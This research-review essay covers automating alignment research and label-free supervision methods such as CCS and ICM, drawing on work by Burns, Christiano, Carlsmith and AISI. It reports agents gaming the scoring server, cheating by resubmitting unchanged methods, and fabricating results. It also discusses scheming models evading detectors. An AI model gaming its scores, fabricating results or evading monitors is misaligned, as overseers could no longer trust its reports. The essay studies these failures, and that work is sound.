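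The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest argument for automating alignment research in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does alignment research at the level of top human experts. He reasons that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP and then have its help. The MVP might also let people succeed where they would fail alone. Carlsmith distinguishes this approach from a complete hand-off, since people could keep checking the research of an AI that is better at it than they are.

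### Scorable and unscorable research

Leike divided alignment research into ordinary machine-learning engineering, such as writing and running the code for an experiment, and everything else alignment requires, such as deciding which experiments would improve oversight. He expected the industry to automate the engineering anyway, so alignment teams would have to find out how to automate the rest.

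The difference is mostly in how people can tell good work from bad. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a UK AISI paper, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call tasks "crisp" if success is verifiable and "fuzzy" if reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus, are easy to supervise. The dangerous ones are those where human judgement is systematically wrong. Carlsmith similarly divides research into work that improves a measured score, normal science, and conceptual research, where people can only think about the question.

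| Task | How people can check it |
|---|---|
| Raise PGR on a fixed dataset | Compute the score |
| Decide whether an experiment supports a hypothesis | Repeat it and examine the statistics |
| Decide what a result on a small test model implies about a deployed one | Expert opinion, often divided |
| Combine many results into an estimate that the next model is safe | No safe check, since a wrong estimate may come to light only after deployment |

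On the tasks in the last two rows, developers have no correct answers to train on. They could train on human approval, but Bowkis and colleagues expect this to leave the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. A label-free signal is attractive because it does not reward approval directly.

A label-free method would have to identify whether a research plan is sound, but soundness may not be the plan's most salient feature. A model has read many research papers and reviews, so a plan's resemblance to work that reviewers praised may stand out more than whether it will produce a true result. The method would then pick out what reviewers like, which is the signal developers were trying to avoid.

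It would also have to leave some questions open. The model may be unable to know whether a result on a small model carries over to a large one, but the confidence terms in existing methods penalize a probability of 0.5.

Combining evidence is harder still. Suppose ten papers each test a new model that has a 50% chance of being a schemer. A model that isn't scheming passes every test, and a scheming one passes each test 55% of the time. If the tests fail independently, ten passes reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.25%. But if all ten papers use the same technique, their errors may be correlated. Say there is a 10% chance that the technique cannot detect scheming at all, and that otherwise a scheming model passes each test half the time, independently. A scheming model still has a 55% chance of passing any one test, but after ten passes the chance of scheming is about 9%.

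Both calculations obey the laws of probability and differ in what they assume about how the tests are related in the world, so a consistency check would accept either. Bowkis and colleagues see the same weakness in existing oversight methods, since debate and similar schemes have no good way to recombine judgements whose errors are correlated.

### Nine agents and a scorable problem

Weak-to-strong training is a convenient test of automated research because results can be scored by PGR. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents work on it. Wen had also led the work on ICM, and Leike was a co-author. Each agent had its own workspace and a deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the data or using interpretability tools. The agents shared findings on a forum and could use each other's code. Wen and colleagues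 removed the labels from the workspaces and had a remote server return a PGR score for each set of predictions.

The weak supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. Both are tiny by 2026 standards, which kept each training run under two hours. The three testbeds were yes-no tasks: which of two chat replies is better, whether a solution to a math problem is correct, and whether a piece of code is correct. Each had one test set like the training data and one that differed from it, which for code meant harder problems.

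For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data: training on weak labels, training only on confident weak labels, teaching the student to write critiques that help the supervisor, and an unsupervised elicitation method. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five more days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

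The contrast overstates the agents' advantage over human researchers. The two people tuned known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many predictions as they liked, so the test set guided their search, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The best score from many attempts on one test set tends to make a method look better than it is.

The starting directions mattered too. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), agents that started without them soon settled on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human baseline, which means a PGR below 0.7. Prescribing a fixed workflow made the results much worse.

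### Two methods the agents found

One method, with a PGR of 0.93, combines Contrast-Consistent Search with swap-consistency, the rule that a preference between two replies should not depend on their order. The agents' pipeline runs as follows, with 16 random starting points whose answers it combines at the end:

1. Show the student every pair of replies in both orders and record its hidden states. Train a probe on each layer with the CCS loss and keep the layer where the loss is lowest. No labels enter this step.
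2. Choose which side of the probe means "better" by checking which choice agrees with the weak labels on a majority of examples.
3. Give each example a weight. If the probe and the weak label agree, the weight is the higher of their two confidences. If they disagree, it is a small fraction of the lower one.
4. Draw a new training set according to the weights and fine-tune the student on it for one pass, with the weak supervisor's probabilities as targets.
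5. Make small random changes to the student's weights, and move towards the changes that make its answers more confident and more consistent under swapping.

Step 2 uses weak labels to choose the probe's sign, which researchers had usually chosen using correct answers. Suppose the probe is right 75% of the time with the correct sign, the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 55% of examples if the sign is right and on 45% if it is wrong. Over 2,000 examples, that difference is far too large to be chance. So a weak supervisor can pick the sign, provided the probe has found the right feature.

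In step 3 the weak labels weight the data, and in step 4 they become training targets, so the method as a whole is weakly supervised. Only the probe search and the final refinement do without them. Step 5 maximizes the average of

$$\big(1 - |\,p - (1 - p')\,|\big) \times |\,2p - 1\,|$$

Here *p* is the probability that the model prefers the first reply, and *p′* is the same probability after the two replies are swapped. The first factor measures consistency, and the second measures confidence. The agents computed the average on 200 unlabelled training examples at a time. Some invented values show what this average rewards.

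| What the student does | *p* | *p′* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly prefers one reply in both orders | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Mildly prefers one reply in both orders | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Favours whichever reply comes first | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| Cannot decide | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

A student that firmly prefers the longer reply, whatever its quality, also scores 0.90. The refinement would reward this as much as a preference for the better reply, just as the CCS loss rewarded a probe for politics. The method presumably avoids this because the student has already learned from weak labels that roughly track quality, and the refinement strengthens whatever preference it starts with. The 0.93 is the score for the whole pipeline, so it doesn't show how much the consistency steps contributed. Three of the agents' other methods, which used signals such as the supervisor's confidence or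 how easily the student learned each example, scored between 0.62 and 0.75. The consistency steps may explain part of the gap, but those methods differ in many other ways too.

The other method estimates how far to trust each weak label, and it reached a PGR of 0.78. It asks the untrained student to compare each pair of replies under several wordings and in both orders, giving, for instance, six opinions per pair. It uses their average as a prior and their spread as a measure of how stable that prior is. It then fits a model of the supervisor's mistakes, in which the error rate depends on the supervisor's confidence, the student's opinion and whether the two agree. Finally, it uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior and the error model into a new label.

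For example, suppose the student gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor chose B. On pairs like this one, the supervisor chooses B 30% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The chance that A is better is then

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

The new label still favours A, but with less confidence. If the supervisor's choice were no better than a coin toss on such pairs, the label would stay at 0.8. The student trains on the new labels, its improved answers feed into a second estimate of the supervisor's mistakes, and the cycle runs twice. The method has no access to correct answers, so a confident error in the student's original prediction can also distort the estimate of when the supervisor errs.

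### Away from the data that produced them

Wen and colleagues then applied two of the agents' ideas, discovered on chat data, to mathematics and code, changing only settings such as learning rates. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics and below zero on code, meaning the student ended up worse than its supervisor. It relied heavily on the untrained student's own answers, which were much weaker on code. Like other elicitation methods, it requires the model to already have the knowledge being elicited.

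The production test failed for a related reason. Anthropic used its own training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences to apply an idea from the April work to Claude Sonnet 4. The best configuration gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the idea as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the posterior-label method, which scored 0.78 on the chat data. The base model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels when it had to answer A or B in a single word. The researchers suspect they elicited these preferences badly, since they tried only one way of asking.

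The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* (2026) reported that the results "vanished in production". That is true of the posterior-label method, but nobody has reported a production test of the method that uses CCS and swap-consistency, so its performance on a large model is unknown.

The agents also gamed the score. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, bypassed the weak supervisor, and tried to extract information about the answers from the scoring system. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught, and reserved mathematics and code for transfer tests partly because those datasets were easier to exploit.

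For label-free supervision, the most important feature of the experiment is that the PGR server scores methods against an answer key. The method with CCS and swap-consistency never trains on a correct answer, but the agents used those scores to select it, tune it and combine its parts. They could not have run this search on a task without an answer key.

To get around this, Anthropic proposes that agents find weak-to-strong methods on scorable tasks, and that developers use the methods that generalize to train agents on fuzzier tasks, such as scoping research projects. The evidence so far comes from smaller shifts than moving from chat preferences to scoping research. The best method's PGR roughly halved when it was moved from chat to code, and another method's gain disappeared on a larger model.

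### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic researchers had also begun to automate safety training. In *A3* (March 2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton presented an agent that reduces problems such as sycophancy and political bias with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner tried a larger version on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and power seeking.

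For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods for a small open model. Each method had about 30 minutes of training on one processor. A separate program measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed on three to five public benchmarks, and took the geometric mean of the results. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scored 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 53%. The program also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities.

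The winning methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). For all ten failures, the top method also improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues found that optimizing a single benchmark did not generalize this way.

They also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety for ideas on seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the researchers 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

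Their results on guidance differ from April's. Giving an agent a human-written idea to start from made no difference, and neither did giving each of five agents a different one. The agents tended to converge on one family of methods for each failure, and those that explored more broadly did no better. One possible explanation is that the published literature already contained good methods for these failures, so agents that had read it needed less variety.

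The training data was partly label-free. The rules forbade copying a stronger model, and 74% of the methods used the target model's own outputs. Of the methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, much like the consistency training Google DeepMind tested in 2025. Good behaviour still meant scoring well on benchmarks, and those scores determined the winning methods.

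The experiment closest to the handover strategy used Claude Sonnet 5 as the researcher and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 as the model to align. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 training sets and found one with about 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the gap in an automated audit of the ten failures. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72% in the released Opus 4.8. The early version had already received some alignment training. The researcher and the model it was aligning were also almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI, so the step from researcher to successor was very small.

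Chen and colleagues had the agent work on all ten failures together because fixing one can worsen another. They give the example of consistency training, citing a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani on how it can entrench misalignment. UK AISI raised the same risk in its 2025 agenda.

Monitoring flagged cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting an unchanged method to get a better score by chance, and none of these attempts became reported results. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to evade detection could do much more. They add that new failures will have no benchmark to optimize, and that some will appear only during work lasting days, which makes every experiment slow. They deliberately chose measurable failures, and they list scalable oversight and eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks too hard to supervise for this approach.

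### How much research AI already does

Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* (2026) reports, citing an internal memo, that Claude writes more than 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before February 2025. Most of this work belongs in Leike's engineering category, where tests show whether the code works. Claude's share of the code is weak evidence of who decides what to build.

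The evidence on open-ended research is less favourable. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, co-author of a study published that August, described agents that abandoned promising leads too early and ignored outside feedback. The study assessed only two papers, however, and involved some subjective choices. Clubic adds that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, also cites a lack of creativity as a reason for doubt.

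Other studies from 2026 attribute the weakness to poor checking. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) examined 800 attempts at 100 research tasks in seven fields and sorted the mistakes into 45 patterns. Its main conclusion is that agents do not compare what they produced with what they found, or act when the two disagree. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that three leading agents routinely failed to carry out and faithfully report experiments, and sometimes fabricated results.

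A label-free test can catch some of these errors. If a paper reports 85% accuracy but its log records 58%, a program or another model can detect the mismatch without knowing the true accuracy. The check would miss an experiment that the agent reported faithfully but designed badly. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) describes a task with this problem. When an agent chooses training data, nothing can confirm that the choice was scientifically meaningful before an expensive training run.

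*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave agents the background to 152 prominent conference papers and compared the agents' decisions with the human researchers'. Across 456 attempts, the agents often failed to reproduce the researchers' main choices. This is weaker evidence of poor judgement, since a different choice could have been as good or better.

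### The argument that unscorable research is the hard part

Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated alignment research could go catastrophically wrong even if no AI is scheming. Agents would produce studies that look convincing but contain unnoticed errors, and together these studies would lead to a confident but false assessment that the next model is safe. In most sciences, later experiments correct such mistakes, but in alignment, researchers may discover them only by deploying a misaligned system.

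They expect AI errors to be harder to find than human ones, and training on approval is only one reason. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for, such as giving an evaluation file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers would have more papers to read, and agents that share weights and training data would tend to make the same mistakes.

Part of this argument doesn't apply to the April experiment, because people invented PGR and could inspect it. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to eventually invent their own metrics, and a hidden flaw in such a metric would affect every study that optimized it. A flawed score does more harm as agents get better at raising it.

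The paper describes two options for hard-to-supervise work: generalization from easier tasks and scalable oversight. Developers cannot measure whether generalization worked unless they can grade the hard task, and scalable oversight still leaves some judgements on which experts disagree. The paper does not treat label-free supervision as a separate option, although the institute's 2025 agenda had classed consistency training as an unsupervised form of scalable oversight. Both objections would also apply to an unsupervised method, because nobody can measure how it generalizes to the hard task and it does not supply a judgement where experts disagree.

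Carlsmith worries about the same tasks but is more hopeful. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating, and that developers should automate that part first and use the results to improve how they evaluate the rest. They can also evaluate the process that produced the research, by studying how an AI behaves on work they can check and how that behaviour generalizes. On this view, automated researchers could run thousands of experiments on when label-free methods fail, long before anyone relied on one for conceptual work.

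Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, also proposes that people solve only part of the problem. In the discussion under Clymer's *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, asked how people who cannot tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could train an AI to give good ones. He imagined an organization whose judges always give the prize to the most reassuring essay. An AI trained on their verdicts would learn to reassure them.

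Clymer first replied with a chain of small steps, in which a simulation of a researcher working for three months builds a simulation of six months' work, then twelve, and so on. Others objected that some problems need long unbroken thought, which many short efforts cannot replace. He then said that the chain was an illustration and that he expected something simpler. Developers would build capability on tasks with checkable answers, then finish with a little training on hard-to-verify ones. In that final stage, they would compare how the AI changes its mind in response to new evidence with how the most reasonable people do. Clymer thinks people need not solve weak-to-strong generalization first, because he expects AI successors to study it themselves.

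Judging how an AI revises its views is easier than judging whether its conclusions are right, and the laws of probability provide a partial, label-free test of those revisions. If a model predicts that evidence E would raise its confidence in a claim, its confidence should rise when it sees E. But the judges in Yudkowsky's example could revise their opinions coherently and still reach the reassuring answer because of the assumptions they started from.

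The exchange then turned to schemers and how training against a detector can spoil it as a test. Clymer suggested using one detector to check the effects of training against another. A critic answered that developers "mostly won't know" whether they had made progress or destroyed their signal, and Clymer agreed that this kind of iteration is tricky.

Researchers also disagree about whether automation would speed up alignment more than capabilities research. Leike told Filan that it would, because far fewer people work on alignment, so the same amount of AI labour would make a bigger difference there. Lermen, in *Where does the race to automate AI research end?* (2026), argues that automation will speed up capabilities much more. One reason, given in a comment in the LessWrong discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is that capabilities research can ultimately be judged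 by objective measures such as revenue, while alignment research depends on human judgement that may be faulty. If the comment is right, the same amount of labour will produce less progress in alignment than in capabilities, and a label-free signal that worked on research judgements would help alignment more than adding agents.

Bowkis and colleagues propose two kinds of task for testing label-free methods. One uses questions that specialists can judge but laypeople cannot, with a specialist's verdict as the hidden answer. The other uses research projects that finished after a model's training data ended, so the model has not seen the results. A label-free method could rank the plans for those projects, and researchers could compare its ranking with the results and with the ranking that human reviewers gave before the results were known.

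## Should it be a core method or a minor check?

The case for making label-free supervision a core method dates from December 2022, when Collin Burns, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, published a forum post to accompany the paper on Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). Paul Christiano, who had co-written ARC's report on eliciting latent knowledge, replied in the comments, and other readers criticized the post's assumptions. Burns was later first author of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper and a co-author of Anthropic's paper on Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), so he has worked on both sides of the question.

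### Burns's case for a core method

Burns wanted to make a superhuman language model honest. His example is a model trained on dated news articles until it can predict future ones. It would contain more knowledge of the world than any person has, but it would still only predict what a newspaper would print. Training it on human approval might limit it to claims people can check, which would waste most of its knowledge, or lead it to produce false claims that nobody catches. Burns wanted answers that people could safely act on as though they were true, and he meant nothing deeper than that by the model's "beliefs."

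He argues that because researchers can only experiment on today's models, they need a reason to think their results will carry over to later ones. Methods that rely on human raters face a sharp change once models know more than the raters. Label-free methods avoid this change because they never consult a rater, so their success on questions people can answer is better evidence of how they will do on questions people can't.

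Burns himself noted an exception, which is that current models may represent only something like "what a human would say is true", while a superhuman model may also represent what is actually true. Experiments on a model with only one of these features can't show that a method would choose correctly between them.

He also used "unsupervised" in a strict sense. A pretrained model can answer without labels for the task, but its answers are predictions of human text, so CCS ignores them and reads the model's hidden states. By that standard, ICM is only weakly unsupervised, because its labels come from the base model's predictions.

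Burns then argued that a superhuman model would represent truth in a simple way. If a prompt contains many questions that are too hard for any person, each followed by the right answer, a good enough predictor should continue with another right answer. To do so, it has to track whether the text so far is correct, just as it tracks whether a review is positive to help predict the next sentence. Networks often store such features as directions in their hidden states, where a small probe can read them. If a model didn't represent truth this way by default, Burns expected that developers could get it to do so with a suitable prompt or a small change in training.

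One reader doubted that tracking truth would help a model predict text more than tracking the views of the most accurate authors. Where those authors share a mistake, a model can predict their next sentence better from the mistake than from the truth. Burns agreed that this was probably the default in many settings, but thought truth would improve prediction in at least some.

The last part of the argument is that few other features look like truth. On a typical question, it helps a model to represent whether a claim is true and whether a person would believe it, but it rarely helps to represent whether Bill Gates would believe it, unless the prompt mentions him. Researchers could therefore list the candidates by finding one feature with a low CCS loss, then searching for another that is uncorrelated with it, and so on. Burns expected two to eight candidates, or one to three bits of uncertainty.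 He thought even ten bits, or 1,024 candidates, would not make much difference.

### Choosing between human opinion and the model's beliefs

Suppose the search returns two features, "what a human would say" and "what the model believes". To tell them apart, Burns would ask questions that only a superhuman model can answer. People wouldn't know the answers, so the human feature should stay near 50%, while the model's own feature should be much closer to 0% or 100%. The probabilities below are invented.

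| Question | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is Paris in France? | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Will this newly designed molecule bind to this protein? | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Will this untested alloy crack at 900 °C? | 0.47 | 0.08 |

Feature 2 is the model's own. To work this out, researchers only need to know that nobody has an opinion on the last two questions, not what the answers are.

A reader objected that people are often confidently wrong, especially when someone has deceived them. In ARC's example of the tampered camera, the human feature would strongly indicate that the diamond is safe. Burns replied that researchers can choose questions on which people have no real view. The reader accepted that this "might just work".

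The test works less well with more than two candidate features. A feature that tracks an overconfident pundit's beliefs would also give firm answers about untested alloys, and so might a feature that has nothing to do with truth. The test can rule out a feature that tracks the beliefs of a human who knows the limits of human knowledge, but if several features give firm answers, it can't identify which one tracks the truth.

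Another reader suggested also testing implications. If a feature marks both "P" and "P implies Q" as true, it should mark Q as true. This reader expected the model's own beliefs to pass more of these tests than its representation of someone else's beliefs, because the model gains less from spending computation on making an imitated view consistent. The tests might therefore rule out a feature that tracks the pundit's beliefs.

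Burns also considered a model that represents what a misaligned AI would say. Such an AI would know as much as the model does, so it would be equally confident on hard questions. He sketched a different test for this case:

1. Find the questions on which the two features disagree. On these, the misaligned one is lying, although nobody knows yet which one that is.
2. Train one classifier to predict the disagreements from the internal activity behind the first feature, and another to predict them from the activity behind the second.
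3. Compare the classifiers. A deliberate liar has to keep track of when it is lying, so the activity behind the lying feature should predict the disagreements better.

The imagined liar in this test is a character the model simulates, and the character doesn't know about the test. Burns assumed from the start that the model itself was not trying to obscure its representations. A reader pointed out that a deceptive model might recognize when it is being studied and represent only what a human would believe, leaving nothing else to find.

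One reader said that a solution relying on incidental properties of networks would probably break if developers trained a model against it. Burns agreed that his proposal would not withstand such training, but he still thought it could give people something like a superhuman oracle to consult while they developed sturdier methods. Even his version of a core method kept a role for human ratings. In another reply, he suggested that people reward text for seeming useful while a method like CCS checks whether it is correct.

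### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed with most of the post and was excited by the idea of methods for which the human level is not an important threshold. He disagreed that researchers had neglected unsupervised methods because those methods seemed impossible. In his view, such methods mostly work when a model represents truth simply enough, and labelled training with a regularizer works under nearly the same condition.

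Suppose, for illustration, that reading the truth off a model takes 10 units of computation and working out what a person would say takes 1,000. A probe trained on human labels with a penalty for computation would learn to read the truth, and a label-free search that favours simple features probably would too. If reading the truth takes 5,000 units instead, both methods would probably fail. Christiano therefore thought that the core question was how simply a model represents truth, and that the choice between supervised and unsupervised methods mattered less.

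Christiano saw validation as the main use of unsupervised methods. Adding whatever labels developers have would make a method "strictly more likely to work", so he saw no reason to leave them out of the final product. But if a method performs well only with the labels, developers should probably assume that it has overfitted. He wasn't sure whether to train on consistency and validate with labels or do the reverse, and he thought researchers should explore both.

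Burns basically agreed that the main use was validation, and admitted that he had slightly misunderstood why others were not more excited. He was less sure what it would mean to validate with consistency. He thought it would add little information if a probe trained on labels also turned out to be consistent. This fits the earlier calculation about passed checks, although developers would learn a good deal more from a failed check.

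The remaining disagreement was about human oversight. Burns hoped to specify so many properties of truth that only truth would satisfy all of them, and he doubted that human oversight would help much with this. He mainly criticized approaches that rely heavily on human feedback, such as debate. He said in an interview that these had a reasonable chance of working, but he objected that they took up a huge share of the field's effort while few people were trying anything new.

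They also read the CCS results differently. Burns had been surprised that anyone could match direct questioning without labels. Christiano thought it unsurprising that a probe could do this, because a model is likely to have a clean feature for what it is about to say. He counted only the improvement over direct questioning, which he estimated at about half the gap between direct questioning and a probe trained on labels. By the paper's averages, it was closer to a quarter. He also found the result hard to interpret in either direction, because the labelled probe might have learned details of the task from its labels.

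Christiano and Burns gave fairly similar odds. Christiano thought it more likely than not that reporting the truth would be simpler than the alternatives, at least for some time past the human level. Burns put his own hypothesis at 75 to 80%, and most of that depended on the qualification that developers could easily modify the model to make it true. Burns guessed that Christiano was at about 60%.

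### Counting the rivals

The strongest objection to Burns's plan came from one reader, who argued that a language model could contain an astronomical number of features that CCS could not distinguish from truth.

Suppose a hidden state consists of three numbers, one for each of three facts. A statement of the first fact is (1, 0, 0) and its negation is (−1, 0, 0), and the other two facts work the same way. A probe has three weights, each either +1 or −1, and it scores a statement by multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Whatever the weights are, a statement and its negation get opposite scores, and every score is 1 or −1, the most confident values possible. There are eight such probes, and only one of them marks all three facts as true. With *d* facts there are 2*ᵈ* such probes.

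The reader thought that real networks probably store facts in groups, such as facts that Democrats accept and Republicans reject, or facts about climate change, rather than one at a time. When truth eventually becomes useful to a network, the network can combine its existing groups and never needs to build a separate feature. With 200 groups, about 10⁶⁰ combinations would satisfy the negation rule.

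Someone replied that a network can't contain exponentially many features because it has a limited number of parameters, and estimated the limit at roughly *d*² log *d* for a network of width *d*. The objector answered that by "feature" he meant any direction with a low CCS loss, since CCS looks for nothing else. Both claims can be true, because the network may compute only a modest number of things while a search over its hidden states can still return any of a vast number of combinations. That is a problem for Burns's plan to list the candidates one by one, unless truth is much more salient than the other combinations.

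As the objector also noted, a huge number of candidates need not be a fatal problem. If each correct label eliminated half of the remaining candidates, 200 labels would be enough to choose among 2²⁰⁰. But a label can only separate candidates that disagree on the question. Ordinary human labels can therefore remove a probe that tracks politics or the word "Banana" fairly easily. They can't remove the rival that ARC worried about, a probe that tracks what a human would say, because it matches the truth on every question that people answer correctly. Burns's test with unanswerable questions is an attempt to distinguish that probe from one that tracks the truth without using labels.

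The objector proposed using all the candidates in a warning system. To judge an input, such as a plan, developers would search for any consistent feature that classifies it differently from inputs that are obviously good. If they found one, they would treat the plan as suspect. The system should never approve a plan that the model represents as bad, because the features searched include the model's own representation of whether a plan is good. It would raise false alarms whenever a human would wrongly object, which the objector considered tolerable for many purposes. However, in the three-fact example, the search could flip any fact, so the system would flag everything. The proposal needs a rule to exclude uninteresting features, so it still faces the question of salience.

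A critic reached a similar conclusion on his blog by a different argument. Because language models are good at role-play, he expected them to contain hundreds of overlapping belief systems, such as those of a superhuman anarchist and a superhuman liberal, instead of the few that Burns expected. The majority among them could be wrong. He added that the CCS experiments compared probes with correct answers, which measures the model's ability on the task, not whether the probes found what the model itself represents as true. A probe that does well on film reviews might fail on a question about the model's own plans.

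### Chan's review

About a year after the post, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan reviewed it together with the paper. He warned that the subject was outside his expertise and that he had spent about eight hours on the review. He had expected the simple approach to fail and was pleasantly surprised by the positive results, and he thought Burns had made a strong case for more work on unsupervised alignment. But in hindsight, he did not think plain CCS looked like a particularly promising way to elicit knowledge from language models.

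Part of Chan's evidence was that contrast pairs, not the consistency loss, account for most of CCS's performance. He also thought that choosing each probe's direction on the test set weakened the claim that CCS uses no labels. Another problem is that the normalization step may not hide which text ended in "Yes".

Suppose some feature equals +1 on 90% of "Yes" texts and −1 on the rest, with the signs reversed for "No" texts. The "Yes" average is 0.8 and the "No" average is −0.8, so subtracting each average leaves +0.2 on most "Yes" texts and −0.2 on most "No" texts. The sign still usually shows which ending a text has. A steep probe could use it to call nearly every "Yes" text true and nearly every "No" text false. The probe would be consistent and confident on about four-fifths of the questions, regardless of the correct answers. When the blog critic raised this possibility, Burns replied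 by email that the method seemed in practice to work instead of finding odd features of this kind. Chan cited later results suggesting that it sometimes does find them.

Chan guessed that simple linear probes would not solve ARC's worst-case problem, because language models probably don't contain a single truth direction. He thought they might still work in the average case, but that only experiments could determine how often. Another reader agreed that the post's ideas were good but said they had spread much further because people had a misleadingly favourable impression of the results.

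### Anthropic's middle position

When an Anthropic team announced its label-free method ICM in 2025, it wrote that unsupervised algorithms could be key to eventually aligning superhuman models if combined with human input, such as a written constitution (a list of principles for the model to follow).

In the plan Wen and colleagues describe, people write the principles of a constitution. For each principle, ICM labels which of two responses follows it better, and developers train an assistant on the labels, as in the Claude experiment. People then check whether the model has interpreted the principles as intended, possibly with the help of scalable oversight.

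That final check addresses an objection a reader raised with Burns. A model might honestly report that an action is "good" but mean something different by the word, so eliciting its belief would accomplish nothing. Suppose a model's constitution requires it to avoid harm, and the model treats any refusal as harmless. ICM could then produce consistent, mutually predictable labels that favour refusing everything. People would have to notice this by looking at the results, and on tasks they can't evaluate, they would need debate or AI critics. So the middle position still depends on the oversight methods that label-free supervision might otherwise replace.

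The logical checks are also a smaller part of ICM than the word "consistency" might suggest. Wen and colleagues credit most of its success to mutual predictability, which draws on everything the model learned in pretraining. When they removed the logical rules, the best runs were often as good as before, but results varied more. Accuracy fell only moderately on TruthfulQA, but on Alpaca the search almost always gave every example the same label. By their account, the rules mainly prevent this kind of collapse, which is similar to the minor role sceptics would give them.

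Follow-up work in 2026 was more cautious. Shrivastava and colleagues matched most of ICM's results with cheaper methods and concluded that closing the gap on these datasets "is not a very high bar". A researcher who mentored follow-up experiments first called the combination of consistency and mutual predictability very interesting, but later doubted that mutual predictability mattered. He said his excitement would depend on results in harder settings, such as one where an AI knows very well what people want to hear but believes something else.

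The same researcher was not very worried about whether such a method is well calibrated. Developers already set a classifier's cut-off to keep false alarms at a level they can tolerate, then test whether it still catches enough bad cases, so they don't rely on its stated probabilities. They can do the same with a label-free classifier, but measuring false alarms requires examples that people know to be harmless.

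No method reliably passed the stress tests that Canavan and colleagues ran, but even they did not conclude that researchers should abandon the approach. They want future work on it to prioritize overcoming the problems they found.

### Google DeepMind's odds and an academic theory

The least favourable published odds come from Google DeepMind. In a summary of their 2023 paper, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues wrote that they had been keen to apply CCS but now thought it unlikely to help directly in carrying out alignment strategies. They were less sure about other unsupervised methods based on consistency. Their odds come from a poll of five of the paper's six authors.

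| Who | Claim | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Burns, 2022 | A superhuman language model will represent truth much as current models represent truth-like features, or developers can easily make it do so | 75–80% |
| Christiano, 2022 | Reporting the truth will be simpler than the alternatives, at least for some time past human level | Better than even |
| Farquhar and colleagues, 2023 | CCS won't directly help alignment strategies | Over 95% |
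| Farquhar and colleagues, 2023 | Unsupervised consistency methods in general won't directly help | 70% |

These numbers conflict less than they appear to, because they describe different claims. Suppose a useful method requires Burns's hypothesis to be true. Someone who gives the hypothesis a 77% chance, and everything else the method needs a 39% chance, would give the method a 30% chance, the same as the Google DeepMind poll. The 30% is also substantial for a research direction, and it covers only direct help.

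These researchers do not dispute the need for a label-free method either. In a talk on the work of Farquhar and colleagues, Vikrant Varma explained that as AI systems get stronger, it becomes easier to measure how well they do a task than to know their reasons for doing it. Without labels for those reasons, people need an unsupervised way to extract the reasons or check the ones the model gives.

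Qiu and colleagues at Oxford, Stanford and other universities treat a family of methods, including debate, as searches for coherent answers. In the version of debate they analyse, one side argues for a claim and the other argues against it, and each repeatedly rewrites its argument after seeing the other's. This is mathematically the same as redrawing one answer at a time given the rest. On this view, a laboratory that relies on debate already uses coherence as a core method. But Google DeepMind plans to use a form of debate in which a human decides who won, and the version Qiu and colleagues analyse has no judge, so the equivalence covers only part of its plan.

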